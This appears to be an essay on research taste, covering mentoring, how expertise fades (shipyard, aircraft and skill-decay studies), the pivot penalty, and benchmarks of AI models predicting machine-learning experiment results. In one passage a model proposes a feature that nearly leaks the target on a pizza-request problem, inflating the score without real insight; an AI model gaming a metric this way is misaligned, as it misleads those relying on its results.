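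In the first exercise, a researcher writes down a list of ideas, asks a mentor to rate each from 1 to 10, and discusses the ones they disagree about. In another, the researcher watches for other people trying ideas the researcher once had, and compares the results with their own expectations. This helps with the problem of rejected options, because someone else has run the experiment. Olah also recommends asking researchers how they choose problems, reading the history of science, and looking for things one's own research community has recently got wrong.

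Researchers who mentor newcomers often advise them to guess their mentor's answer before hearing it, then work out why the two differ. They also suggest writing down a prediction before each experiment and checking it afterwards. Both habits should help newcomers learn more from each answer or experiment.

However, a mentor's verdict is only a substitute for a result. If the mentor's mistakes are random, they will tend to cancel out over a long list of ideas, but the student will pick up a consistent prejudice. Olah quotes another AI researcher, Christian Szegedy, as saying that he made most of his errors by listening to respected mentors and did his best work on ideas they had dismissed. Olah sees some truth in this but warns of survivorship bias, since people who ignored good advice and failed are less likely to be interviewed.

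Schulman's *How to do research* suggests watching which ideas prosper and which ones people forget. This relies on what happened rather than on anyone's opinion. But it takes years, and an idea can prosper because it is fashionable.

Olah also warns against trying to pick the perfect problem before doing any research. A newcomer can instead help with someone else's project to get practical experience without committing to a direction. The British laser builders did something similar when they visited laboratories that already had a working laser.

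### What writing can pass on

Know-how can stay unwritten because its holders keep it secret, don't realise it matters, or can't express it. More open publication would solve the first problem, and the second requires further experiments to find out what matters. Practice is the sole remedy only when people can't express what they know. The laser study can't show how often that happened, because secrecy and ignorance of what mattered were holding back the same laboratories.

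Good questions can also help experts put some of their tacit knowledge into words. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could tell that a premature baby had a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but couldn't at first explain how. Researchers asked them to go through particular cases in detail and identified a range of warning signs, some new to the medical literature, then wrote a training programme for new nurses. Interviews with expert researchers might similarly yield more than their textbooks do, if the interviewer asks about particular decisions rather than general principles.

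Writing probably conveys research taste best when the lessons hold across many projects, such as common flaws in experimental design. It probably works worst for knowing which details matter in a set-up that people are still working out. To learn that, newcomers need contact with someone who has done the work, but not a long apprenticeship. Of the twelve transfers of laser know-how that Collins traced, only four involved people moving between laboratories for any length of time. The rest took visits and telephone calls, although most of the recipients already knew a good deal about lasers.

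Papers also convey less than writing could, because they usually leave out rejected ideas, failed experiments and what everyone expected beforehand. If a laboratory recorded all of these, a newcomer could practise by guessing each result before looking at it. This would give far quicker feedback than research normally does, but only on questions the laboratory had already thought worth asking.

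## How fast does expertise lose its value?

A researcher who goes back to running experiments after five years in management will have worse judgement, partly because they have forgotten things and partly because some of what they remember is out of date. If they also take up a new problem, they will lose more because not all of their experience transfers. If their first year back goes badly, nobody will be able to tell which of these losses caused it.

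Forgetting, obsolescence and a change of topic call for different remedies. Regular practice prevents forgetting, but it doesn't prevent obsolescence if it uses last decade's problems, and it doesn't help much with a change of topic. An AI model whose weights never change doesn't forget, so evidence about forgetting applies more to the people and companies that build it than to the model.

Economists and psychologists have studied these losses by measuring labour hours, salaries and citations rather than research taste itself, and those measures also depend on many other things.

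### Forgetting in the shipyards

During the Second World War, American shipyards built about 2,700 Liberty ships, cargo ships of a standard design. Economists have long used the yards to study learning because many of them made nearly the same product. The usual method measured a yard's experience by the total number of ships it had built, so this measure could only grow.

Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990), in *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, allowed it to shrink. They gave each yard a stock of knowledge, K, which changes from month to month:

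K this month = λ × K last month + ships built this month

The number λ is the share of knowledge that a yard keeps from one month to the next. If λ is 1, the yard keeps everything and K is its total output. This model resembles the stock equation for research taste, with forgetting as the only loss. Argote and colleagues looked for the λ that best explained the yards' output, given their labour and equipment. They concluded that knowledge depreciates rapidly, and that total output greatly overstates how much knowledge lasts. A summary in the physicist César Hidalgo's 2025 book, quoted in the essay *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, puts their estimates at a loss of 15% to 25% a month.

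A half-life makes such rates easier to compare. It is the time a yard would take to lose half its knowledge if it stopped building ships, and it equals ln(0.5)/ln(λ) months:

| Share kept each month | Half-life | Share left after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 2.4 months | 3% |
| 0.85 | 4.3 months | 14% |
| 0.94 | 11 months | 48% |
| 0.96 | 17 months | 61% |
| 0.97 | 23 months | 69% |
| 1 | None | 100% |

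Performance declines more slowly than knowledge. If labour per ship falls by 20% whenever experience doubles, as Wright found for aircraft, then it rises by 25% whenever experience halves. After an idle year, a yard that kept 96% of its experience each month would need about 17% more labour per ship, while one that kept 75% would need about three times as much as before.

At the lower figure, a yard keeps 75% of its stock of experience each month. If it builds at a steady rate, that stock can never exceed four months' worth of output, and it reaches 97% of that limit in the first year. If research taste behaved like this, someone with 20 years of experience would be barely better at choosing experiments than someone with one year. At 0.96, the limit is 25 months' worth and reaching 97% of it takes about seven years, which seems more plausible for a research career.

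### Why the shipyard estimates disagree

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, re-estimated the yards' forgetting from primary sources at the National Archives. The new rates were much smaller and "may well be zero". In his book, Hidalgo puts them at 3% to 6% a month and adds that an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right at 6%, but at 3% it would take almost two years.

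One study of these shipyards found a half-life of ten weeks and another found possibly no forgetting, because nobody can observe a yard's knowledge directly. Economists infer it from whatever part of the yard's output they can't explain in other ways, so anything missing from their data can look like learning or forgetting. For example, if a yard switched from plain cargo ships to a more complicated version, its labour per ship would jump, and an economist who had only a count of ships would conclude that the yard had forgotten something. Thompson had richer records and could allow for changes in the mix of products.

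Estimates of forgetting also depend on the assumed shape of the learning curve. A shipyard may stop improving because it forgets as fast as it learns, or because it has reached the limit of what its methods and machines allow, and both produce the same plateau. An economist who assumes that learning never stops will have to attribute the plateau to forgetting. A long interruption in production would help distinguish the two explanations, since only a yard that forgets should do worse afterwards, but countries at war try to keep their shipyards busy.

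The yards may also have learned less to begin with than their productivity gains suggest. Thompson (1997), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, examined Calship, one of the largest yards. Its output per worker rose as it invested heavily in equipment and the quality of its ships fell. Thompson measured quality by the chance that a ship would develop fractures serious enough to threaten its crew. A yard buys machinery and gains experience over the same months, so an economist with poor data on the machinery will credit its effects to experience.

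I expect any attempt to measure taste from a laboratory's output to face the same confusion. A team's experiments may become less informative because its computing budget fell or because it has already answered the easy questions, and either would look like fading judgement from the outside.

### Aircraft, pizzas and architects

*Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) studies a manufacturer that went through a long production slowdown, which the shipyards did not. Lockheed began making the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner, around 1970 and cut production sharply in the middle of the decade. Labour per aircraft had been falling, as a learning curve predicts, but it rose again during the slowdown. Benkard estimated that Lockheed kept about 96% of its experience each month, a half-life of 17 months. Experience also transferred only partly from one version of the aircraft to the next,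 so some of it lost its value when the product changed, apart from any forgetting.

A slowdown is ambiguous too, though, because it can raise costs even if everyone remembers their job. The Minneapolis Fed's *Is Forgetting a Problem* describes two economists, Nickelsburg and Pilarski, who raised this issue about aircraft factories. They had worked on production costs at McDonnell Douglas in the 1980s and had seen what happens on an assembly line when orders dry up.

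Outside heavy industry, the results range from rapid forgetting to almost none. *The Acquisition, Transfer, and Depreciation of Knowledge in Service Organizations* followed 36 pizza stores in Pennsylvania week by week for a year and a half. Their costs fell with experience, but what they learned depreciated rapidly. *Learning and Knowledge Depreciation in Professional Services* used seven years of project data from an architectural engineering firm and found virtually no depreciation, and that the firm learned faster as its experience grew.

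Staff turnover may explain part of the contrast, if pizza stores lose their workers sooner than engineering firms do. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* studied ambulance companies and found that turnover had about twice the effect of fading individual skills. According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, know-how also fades faster when people hold it than when a firm has built it into technology, but technology can't adapt by itself to a new problem.

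Forgetting can also be modest. The University of Illinois reports on a study of more than 2,700 quality improvement projects at 295 suppliers to a car manufacturer. Forgetting affected 16% of the quality gains from repetition and 13% of those from deliberate efforts to improve.

The engineering firm is the closest of these to a research laboratory, since its staff are professionals who work on one project after another and leave documents behind. But it is only one firm, and its designs probably changed more slowly than AI models do. AI companies keep code and records of their experiments, which should limit forgetting, but they also lose researchers to one another. When a researcher moves to a rival, the old employer loses some taste but the field does not, so the rate of forgetting could be high in individual companies and still be low across AI research.

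### How quickly individuals forget

People lose skills when they stop using them, and psychologists can measure this without turnover or machinery affecting the results. In *Forgetting and the Learning Curve*, paid volunteers spent four to eight hours learning two tasks, one of them assembling and taking apart a mechanical device, and repeated the tasks up to 114 days later. The amount they had learned and the length of the break together explained 71% of the variation in forgetting among the 31 people with usable results. Fast learners forgot no faster or slower than slow ones.

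An individual's memory probably doesn't decay with a constant half-life. *100 Years of Forgetting* (Rubin and Wenzel, 1996) begins with the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus, who learned lists of nonsense syllables and measured how much time he saved when he relearned them later. His retention dropped rapidly at first and then levelled off. Suppose someone forgets half of a subject in the first month. With a constant half-life, they would have 0.02% left after a year, but with a curve like Ebbinghaus's they would still have a useful amount. Short studies can therefore make long-run forgetting look much worse than it is.

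The broadest evidence on trained skills comes from *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur et al., 1998), which combined 189 results from 53 articles. People tested within a day of training had lost almost nothing. After more than a year without practice, average performance was 1.4 standard deviations lower, so a typical person did worse than about 92% of people had done at the end of training. This drop is measured against the spread of scores, so it doesn't show what fraction of the skill people lost and can't be converted into a half-life. For example, if scores at the end of training averaged 90 out of 100 with a standard deviation of 5 points, a drop of 1.4 standard deviations would leave the average at 83.

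Arthur and colleagues found larger losses in cognitive tasks than in physical ones, and in tasks that require accuracy rather than speed. Choosing experiments is a cognitive task that requires accuracy, so taste might fade relatively quickly in someone who stopped using it. But most researchers choose experiments every week, so they probably lose little by forgetting, and the evidence from shipyards and memory experiments is a poor guide to how fast their taste depreciates.

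### When the field moves on

Obsolescence affects people who never stop practising. Deming and Noray (2020), in *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, looked for it in American graduates' pay. They used online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to measure how quickly the skills employers asked for changed in each occupation. They describe the value of experience as a race between learning on the job and the obsolescence of old skills, which is close to Sourbut's picture of taste.

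Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start out earning much more than other graduates, but their advantage shrinks quickly. An earlier version of the paper estimated that it shrinks by more than half in the first decade of work. Pay also rises less with age in occupations where skills change faster, which is consistent with experience there going out of date. Many technical graduates leave those occupations as they get older.

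If the pay advantage halves in ten years, it shrinks by about 0.6% a month, far slower than the forgetting Benkard found at Lockheed. But pay reflects new learning as well as old skills. A programmer who loses a tenth of their useful skills each year and replaces them all will see no fall in pay, so skills could be becoming obsolete much faster than 0.6% a month.

A shrinking wage advantage can also overstate how fast skills lose value. Suppose a computer science graduate starts on 140 and a history graduate on 100, and ten years later they earn 180 and 150. The advantage has halved from 40% to 20%, but perhaps only because the history graduate learned a great deal at work. The comparison between fast-changing and slow-changing occupations is better evidence of obsolescence, but it covers all the skills employers pay for, and few of the graduates have jobs that involve choosing experiments.

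In *Obsolescence of Knowledge and Career Publication Profiles*, McDowell (1982) compared academic fields to find out where a career break would set a researcher back the most. McDowell inferred the rate of obsolescence from how quickly each field stopped citing older work. Knowledge lasted much longer in English and history than in physics and chemistry, so a physicist who took a few years off would have more catching up to do than a historian. The ranking fits Sourbut's expectation that taste depreciates slowly in steady fields, but citations are a rough measure of usefulness. Physicists use Newton's laws all the time but rarely cite them, because every reader knows them. A field can also keep its lessons about good experiments long after it stops citing the papers they came from.

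The First World War served as a rough natural experiment. It interrupted scientific contact between the Allied countries and the Central Powers, and Allied scientists prolonged the break with a boycott after the fighting ended. *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger, 2018) compares scientists who had relied on leading research from abroad with those who had relied on leading research from home. After 1914, those who had relied on foreign research published fewer papers in top journals and produced less research that earned Nobel Prize nominations. They also introduced fewer new scientific terms, including terms that later appeared in patents.

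These scientists had not forgotten how to do research, and the war disrupted both groups' work, so lack of access to the frontier is a good explanation for the difference. That lack of access may have harmed their judgement or simply left them without results to build on. The two are hard to separate because even a well-designed experiment is worth almost nothing if someone abroad has already answered the question.

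When scientists lost access to research during the war, productivity fell twice as much among those who had relied on the top 1% of it as among those who had relied on the top 3%. Keeping taste up to date may therefore depend more on access to a few important results than on how much researchers read. Researchers outside the leading AI companies face a milder version of this problem. The companies don't publish many of their best results, but outside researchers can still read a great deal of published work and test many ideas on models that anyone can download.

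### Moving to a new problem

Researchers who change topics lose some of the benefit of their experience all at once. In *The Pivot Penalty in Research*, Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025) measured this loss across millions of papers and patents. They used the journals each author cited to calculate how far a paper was from the author's earlier work.

Hill and colleagues measure the size of a scientist's pivot by comparing the journals cited in a new paper with those cited in the scientist's earlier papers. Suppose a biologist's earlier papers took half their references from journal A and half from journal B, and a new paper takes half from A and half from C. As shares of A, B and C, the earlier work is (0.5, 0.5, 0) and the new paper is (0.5, 0, 0.5). The cosine similarity of two such lists is 1 when the proportions are identical and 0 when the lists have no journal in common. The size of the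 pivot is 1 minus the similarity. Here the similarity is 0.5, so the pivot is also 0.5. For patents, they use the technology classes of the cited patents instead of journals.

They then counted how often the work became a hit, meaning that it ranked in the top 5% by citations for its field and year. Hits became steadily rarer as the pivots got larger:

| | Smallest pivots | Largest pivots |
|---|---|---|
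| Papers that became hits | 7.4% | 2.2% |
| Patents that became hits | 8.0% | 3.8% |

The penalty appears even when Hill and colleagues compare papers by the same person, so it is not explained only by weaker researchers changing topic more often. It holds across fields, career stages and levels of funding, and it has grown over the past five decades.

People may still choose to move at a bad time, for example when they have exhausted their old line of work and have no good ideas. Hill and colleagues therefore looked at events that researchers hadn't chosen. Some researchers had to change direction after journals retracted papers they had relied on, and many others turned to COVID-19 in 2020. In both cases, larger pivots did worse. The pandemic is weaker evidence about ordinary changes of topic because so many people rushed into the same subject.

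Lost reputation could explain part of the gap in citations, since readers in the new field don't know the newcomer, who has fewer friends there to cite the work. It fits the patent results less well, because patents from larger pivots also had lower market value. The penalty also appears among young researchers, who have little reputation to lose.

The possibility that newcomers face harder problems is more difficult to rule out. A newcomer may take on an ambitious question because established researchers have already claimed the easier ones, or may lack the equipment and practical skill to answer an ordinary one. Either would lower the chance of a hit even if the newcomer's taste were perfect.

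There is some evidence for lost judgement. Papers that involve large pivots tend not to draw on well-established combinations of earlier work. Experienced researchers may stick to those combinations because they have learned what works, and a newcomer hasn't. DellaVigna and Pope found that publishing on a topic didn't improve academics' forecasts, which points the other way. But those forecasts were about what motivates people to press keys, which almost anyone can imagine, whereas a physicist who moves into immunology has no such everyday experience to draw on. Lost judgement probably explains some of the pivot penalty, but nobody knows how much.

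The figures are also hard to apply to AI research because AI researchers publish mostly at a few large conferences. Someone who moved from image recognition to language models might cite much the same venues as before, so a measure based on venues would record a small pivot even if most of the person's intuitions no longer worked.

Hill and colleagues also measure success relative to other papers from the same field and year, and 5% of papers are hits by definition. If a new kind of AI model made every researcher's taste worse by the same amount, the share of hits would not change, and their data would not show the loss.

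## How well do AI systems judge experiments before running them?

AI models are becoming good at predicting which changes to a program will raise its score. It is less clear whether they can tell which experiments are worth running, because researchers have hardly tested this directly. Most of the evidence comes from general-purpose models that weren't trained specifically to judge experiments.

### Good scores and informative results

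Suppose a team is considering two changes to an AI model and could adopt both. Change A will almost certainly raise the model's score by 1 point. Change B is equally likely to raise it by 4 points or lower it by 4. A has the better predicted score, but the team could adopt A without testing it, so a test of A is worth almost nothing. A test of B is worth 2 points on average, because the team has an even chance of gaining 4 and can discard B if it lowers the score.

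Predicting an experiment's score is only part of judging it. A research team also has to know how uncertain the prediction is and what it would do after each possible result. Most tests measure how well models predict scores, because researchers can check a predicted score by running the experiment but have no equally simple way to check how informative the experiment was.

### Predicting what a change will do

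*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) used eight small problems from past data-science competitions, such as predicting taxi fares and identifying dog breeds. Each problem began with a program that scored near the middle of the competition's leaderboard. A model proposed four changes to the program and two follow-ups to each, then carried out all 12. Three models did this on every problem, producing 288 ideas, of which 269 had usable results. The researchers asked for half the ideas to raise the score and the other half to lower it while still looking like sensible proposals.

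Five models then read the problem, the current program and its score, the idea and the new code, and predicted the new score. Scores on different problems aren't directly comparable, so Bansal and colleagues expressed each score change in standard deviations of all the score changes on the same problem. The last two models in the table are open-weight, so anyone can download them.

| Model | R² | Share of the best idea's gain | Direction right |
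|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.49 | 70% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.41 | 64% | 78% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.38 | 62% | 76% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.18 | 42% | 72% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.13 | 36% | 69% |

R² measures how closely the predictions follow the results, on a scale from 0 to 1. It is the square of their correlation, so Opus 5.5's R² of 0.49 means a correlation of 0.7. If predictions and results are both normally distributed, Landesberg's formula for an imperfect judge makes the correlation equal to the share of the possible gain kept in best-of-N selection, which is 70% for Opus 5.5. Kimi K3 has about a quarter of Opus 5.5's R², so it keeps about half as much of the gain.

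The share might be lower in ordinary research. Half of these ideas came from a model that was trying to make results worse, whereas a team normally chooses among ideas that somebody expects to help. The effects of such ideas are probably more alike, which makes the ideas harder to rank. If their effects had half the variance and Opus 5.5 made errors of the same size, its correlation would fall from 0.70 to 0.57. But Bansal and colleagues ran each idea only once, so some of Opus 5.5's apparent errors may be random variation between runs. The bell curve is also a rough fit, because most ideas hardly changed the score and a few changed it a lot.

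The models that proposed the ideas moved the score in the direction they intended about three quarters of the time, which makes getting the direction right for 82% of ideas less impressive. Someone who knew only the intended direction could have matched or slightly beaten GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 by always predicting that direction. Opus 5.5 did better than that without knowing what the proposer intended.

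When the models proposed ideas to raise the score, 88% of Fable 5.1's succeeded, compared with 62% of GPT-6 Astra's and 52% of Kimi K3's. Yet Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were almost equally good at predicting results. This suggests that coming up with good ideas is partly separate from judging them, a distinction Sourbut illustrates with a chef and a food critic. But GPT-6 Astra may just have proposed riskier ideas.

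### Where the predictions go wrong

Accuracy varied widely between problems. Opus 5.5 had an R² of 0.94 for detecting toxic comments but only 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. GPT-6 Astra had an R² of 0.81 on one problem and 0.02 on another, where the idea it ranked highest would have been little better than a random pick. With only about 34 ideas per problem, one or two large changes can shift these figures a lot. Even so, a team that relied on the average could badly misjudge a model's accuracy on the team's own problem.

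Bansal and colleagues also found that all five models underestimate large changes. When the score rose by 2 standard deviations, Opus 5.5 typically predicted a rise of about 1.2, and Kimi K3 a rise of about 0.5. But even an ideal forecaster would show this pattern, since the largest changes are partly due to luck and causes nobody could have foreseen.

A team usually has a model's prediction first and wants to estimate the actual change from it. Bansal and colleagues fitted a line in the other direction, with a slope of 0.61 for Opus 5.5, so the prediction rises by 0.61 standard deviations for each extra standard deviation of actual change. Dividing R² by this slope shows that for each extra standard deviation Opus 5.5 predicts, the actual change is only about 0.8 standard deviations larger. For Kimi K3, it is about 0.6 larger. By this measure, the models' predictions are too extreme, and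 a team should scale them down before deciding whether an idea is worth its cost, though scaling them all down equally doesn't change which idea ranks first.

One of the ideas shows how predicting a score differs from spotting an informative experiment. On one problem, models had to predict which requests for free pizza on an internet forum would succeed. Fable 5.1 proposed adding a column to show whether the data named the person who gave the pizza, which nearly reveals whether the request succeeded. The score rose by 2.75 standard deviations, and Opus 5.5 had predicted 2.96. The prediction was very accurate, but a researcher would learn almost nothing about machine learning from the run.

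On the dog-breed problem, GPT-6 Astra proposed a much stronger restraint on the size of the initial classifier's internal numbers and expected it to lower the score. Opus 5.5 agreed and predicted a fall of 1.29, but the score rose by 1.00. A researcher would have learned more from this surprise than from the pizza result, even though the wrong prediction lowers Opus 5.5's accuracy. Bansal and colleagues asked for a single predicted score, so their results can't show whether the models could identify their less reliable predictions.

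The study also didn't include human engineers' predictions of the same results, so it can't show whether Opus 5.5 predicts them better or worse than people do.

### Thinking longer or trying things out

The three strongest models scored higher with more reasoning. Between their lowest and highest reasoning settings, R² rose from 0.35 to 0.49 for Opus 5.5, from 0.31 to 0.41 for Fable 5.1 and from 0.28 to 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 hardly changed. Because the samples are small, only GPT-6 Astra's improvement is clearly more than chance, though Opus 5.5's comes close.

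This would let Opus 5.5 keep 70% of the gain, up from 59%. A team choosing among ten ideas would get about the same benefit by leaving the reasoning setting low and generating 18 ideas instead. Sourbut's doubts about deliberation mostly concerned the returns from generating and sifting more proposals. Using extra reasoning to improve judgment is more promising, though here it helped only models that were already fairly good judges.

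Small experiments helped much more. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,000 pairs of candidate programs from earlier runs of AI research agents, which write and test their own machine-learning programs. A model had to predict which program in each pair would lead to the higher score after later revisions. Random guessing would be right half the time.

| How the model decided | Correct choices |
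|---|---|
| GPT-5, by reading and reasoning | 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by reading and reasoning | 67% |
| Opus 4.8, after reading the arguments of three models | 69% |
| GPT-5, with 5 minutes of pilot experiments | 79% |
| GPT-5, with 30 minutes | 83% |
| GPT-5, with 4 hours | 84% |

Five minutes of pilot experiments improved GPT-5's accuracy by about 14 percentage points, roughly three times the gain from combining three models' judgments. This supports Sourbut's view that reasoning can't replace experience, since even a short, crude experiment provides information that none of the models could work out. Extending the pilots from 5 minutes to 4 hours added only another 5 or 6 points.

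The models also chose better when they could see more of the programs the agent had already tried, along with their scores. When a model's explanation cited at least five of these scores, its choice was right 81% of the time, compared with 65% when it cited none. Models may cite more evidence in easy cases, which could explain some of the gap. Still, the results fit the idea that taste comes from seeing how similar experiments turned out, and a model can apparently acquire some of it within a single task.

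This test is closer in one respect to research taste than predicting an immediate score is. The winning program in each pair was the one whose later versions eventually did better, so a program could win despite a poor first result. However, the agents that produced the data usually built on programs that scored well early, which gave those programs more chances to improve. Foster and colleagues acknowledge this bias and base their main claims on whether better choices helped an agent as it worked.

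### What better choices are worth in computing time

Foster and colleagues gave an agent called AIRA-dojo 24 hours on one graphics processor for each of 20 machine-learning problems. The agent repeatedly takes its best program so far, writes a new version, runs it and records the score. In the main test, it wrote 15 new versions at each step but ran only one in full. The unguided agent effectively picked that version at random.

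A "research preference model" makes the choice instead. The simpler variant is an ordinary language model that compares two versions at a time in a knockout tournament and can refer to earlier programs and their scores. The other first runs pilot experiments for up to five minutes, such as training on part of the data, and uses the findings to choose. Foster and colleagues noticed that the model tended to stop its pilots early, so they told it it had 45 minutes. Both variants ran on Qwen3.6-27B, a fairly small open-weight model that also wrote the programs.

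| How the agent chose | Final score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| By reading and reasoning | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| With pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |

A score of 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark came out, and 0 is the worst result from any tested agent. For comparison, Foster and colleagues also ran all 15 versions at each step and kept the best, without counting the extra time against the agent, which gave a score of 0.748. The simpler variant therefore achieved about 42% of the improvement available from better choices at each step, and the variant with pilots about 70%.

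The last column expresses taste in units of computing power. The simpler variant reached the unguided agent's final score about 1.6 times as fast, the same gain as running the unguided agent on a processor that much faster. This figure leaves out the time the model spent reading and comparing programs, which was about 40 minutes in a full run. Including that time lowers the final score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

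The multiplier depends on the endpoint chosen for the comparison. The variant with pilots progressed slowly at first, because these small experiments used up computing time, but it later overtook the variant without them. A team with only a few hours might do better without pilots, whereas over a full day their benefits outweigh the computing time they use.

It also measures the advantage over random choice, which no competent researcher relies on. A human choosing among the same 15 versions might have saved just as much time. The advantage was also uneven, and on a randomly chosen problem, a guided run beat an unguided one only about 59% of the time, with a margin of error that barely excludes 50%.

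Information raises the agent's score only if it leads to a better program. A failed run might still help, because the model can use the result when it makes its next choice. But an experiment that explained why a whole family of methods works would add nothing to the score if it didn't improve the current program.

### Choosing the next step in real research

Research often has no score to improve, as when someone is trying to find out why a training run keeps crashing. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes how the company tested its Claude models on problems of this kind. Anthropic reviewed its researchers' sessions with Claude from January to March 2026 and picked 129 moments where the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see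 how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher chose the better next step.

The judge preferred the suggestion of Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, 51% of the time, and that of Mythos Preview, from April 2026, 64% of the time. Anthropic cautions that this isn't a like-for-like comparison between models and people, because it chose moments when the person had room to do better. Even a model with the same judgement as the researchers would probably be preferred more than half the time.

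Anthropic also tested 127 moments where the researcher's next step was already strong, and the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. If that rate applied to Mythos Preview, and every moment in research were either a detour or a strong step, the judge would prefer the model's suggestions more than half the time only if more than two thirds of the moments were detours. This calculation is crude because real sessions also contain many ordinary moments, but it shows why a 64% success rate on detours doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than the researchers.

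The 20% figure also shows that the judge didn't always prefer what Claude wrote, though it could still have had a milder bias. Bansal and colleagues found no sign that models overrated their own ideas, but those models were predicting numbers, so a familiar writing style had less room to influence the result.

A bigger difficulty is that hindsight can bias the judge. Suppose a run could be crashing because of corrupted data or a memory fault, and a quick check would show which. One model suggests the check, and another guesses that memory is to blame and suggests a fix. If the judge knows that memory was the cause, it may prefer the lucky guess, although the check was the better choice given what anyone knew at the time. The judge also can't see where a model's suggestion would have led, because nobody followed it. This evaluation comes closer to measuring informative choices than any prediction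 of scores does, but it partly measures whether a model can guess the answer.

With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of 8 or 9 points. Mythos Preview's 64% is clearly above half, but the improvement over Opus 4.5 could be from about 1 to 25 points. The true uncertainty may be smaller, because both models were tested on the same moments, or larger if many of the moments came from a few researchers.

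### Judging whole projects

*TastyBench* tested how well models judge whole research projects, using the speed at which a paper collects citations as a stand-in for how much it helps other researchers. It ranked 38 papers from early 2024 by how quickly they gained citations in their first 15 months. All of them were on improving language models' reasoning through reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. Models then read descriptions of the papers' core ideas, without the results, and repeatedly chose between two of them. *TastyBench* turned these choices into a second ranking and compared it with the first.

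Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did about equally badly, even when instructed to predict citations. Longer descriptions of the methods barely helped. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a correlation of 0.525 when it read each paper's full introduction and methods, but those sections often discuss the results.

The creators concluded that leading models didn't have superhuman research taste. No human researchers had ranked the same papers, so the creators couldn't tell whether the models were worse than people. Experts might have failed too, since citations depend on fashion and on the authors' reputations, which a description of the idea doesn't include. The creators had also left out papers with fewer than 20 citations, which removed most of the obvious failures, and with only 38 papers they could easily have missed a modest ability. The three models are at least a year old, so the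 negative result is weak evidence about current ones.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new AI evaluations as part of the work for *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR researchers then scored the designs, so this test relied on expert opinion instead of citations. An evaluation is an experiment on an AI model, so of all these tests this one comes closest to measuring whether a model can propose informative experiments. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff didn't consider any of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

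The models are improving, however. METR rates newer ones such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models from a year earlier. A design can presumably meet that bar even if METR's staff wouldn't want to use it. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests that their difficulty with open-ended judgement isn't limited to experiments.

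Expert opinion can also be wrong, since METR's staff could reject a good design because it was unfamiliar. But they design evaluations for a living and have a use for good ones, so their verdict is probably a better measure of usefulness than a citation count. Expert review takes staff time, though, whereas a computer can grade thousands of coding tasks automatically. Matt Putz, who worked on the METR study, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

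## Can taste be trained into AI systems, and does it stay current?

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argued in a forum comment that AI companies could train research taste by having models predict the results of tens of thousands of experiments, large and small. A model can learn from each experiment because the result shows clearly whether its prediction was right. People can't be trained on that many, since someone who runs an experiment every working day sees about 250 results a year, while a model can train on thousands in a few hours. Greenblatt suggested using the predictions to estimate each experiment's value of information, so that a team would skip an experiment if the model was already sure of the result.

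In another discussion, Sourbut considered a model that had learned from an organisation's research logs and interviews with its researchers. It would compete with the experience of everyone in the organisation, which is larger overall but more tacit and spread across many people. They can't easily pool that experience, which helps the model, but it is also hard to turn into training data. Another participant thought AI systems could gather more data in a year than an expert sees in a lifetime. Sourbut accepted that they could gather that much but doubted that it would be the right data, because taste at the frontier requires contact with frontier experiments, whether direct or second-hand.

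### Training on experimental outcomes

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, built the first benchmark for predicting which of two research ideas will do better in experiments. They collected pairs of competing ideas from AI conference papers, such as two ways of getting a chatbot to break its safety rules. The correct answer was the idea that had won on more of the paper's tests. They then fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1, giving it further training on this one task, with 6,000 pairs. A person running one experiment every working day would need about 24 years to see that many results.

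They then tested GPT-4.1 on 1,585 other pairs, each with at least one idea published after June 2024, the model's knowledge cut-off. It got about 52% of the pairs right before fine-tuning and 77% after.

Wen and colleagues asked about each pair twice, with the ideas in opposite orders, and counted the pair as wrong if the answer changed. Random guessing would score 25%, and a model that always picked the first idea would score 0%. GPT-4.1's original 52% may therefore be better than guessing, and part of its improvement may come from learning to ignore the order.

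Fine-tuning worked only when GPT-4.1 learned to give the answer directly. When Wen and colleagues trained it on its own written reasoning, keeping only the reasoning that had reached the right answer, it scored 48%. They suspect that this reasoning was often unsound, since the model was poor at the task before fine-tuning.

For a human comparison, 25 researchers judged 45 pairs on language-model topics from the test set. Five researchers judged each pair, and each spent about nine minutes on it. Their majority vote was right for 22 pairs (48.9%), compared with 29 (64.4%) for the fine-tuned system, which could also search older papers. The gap of seven pairs could be luck.

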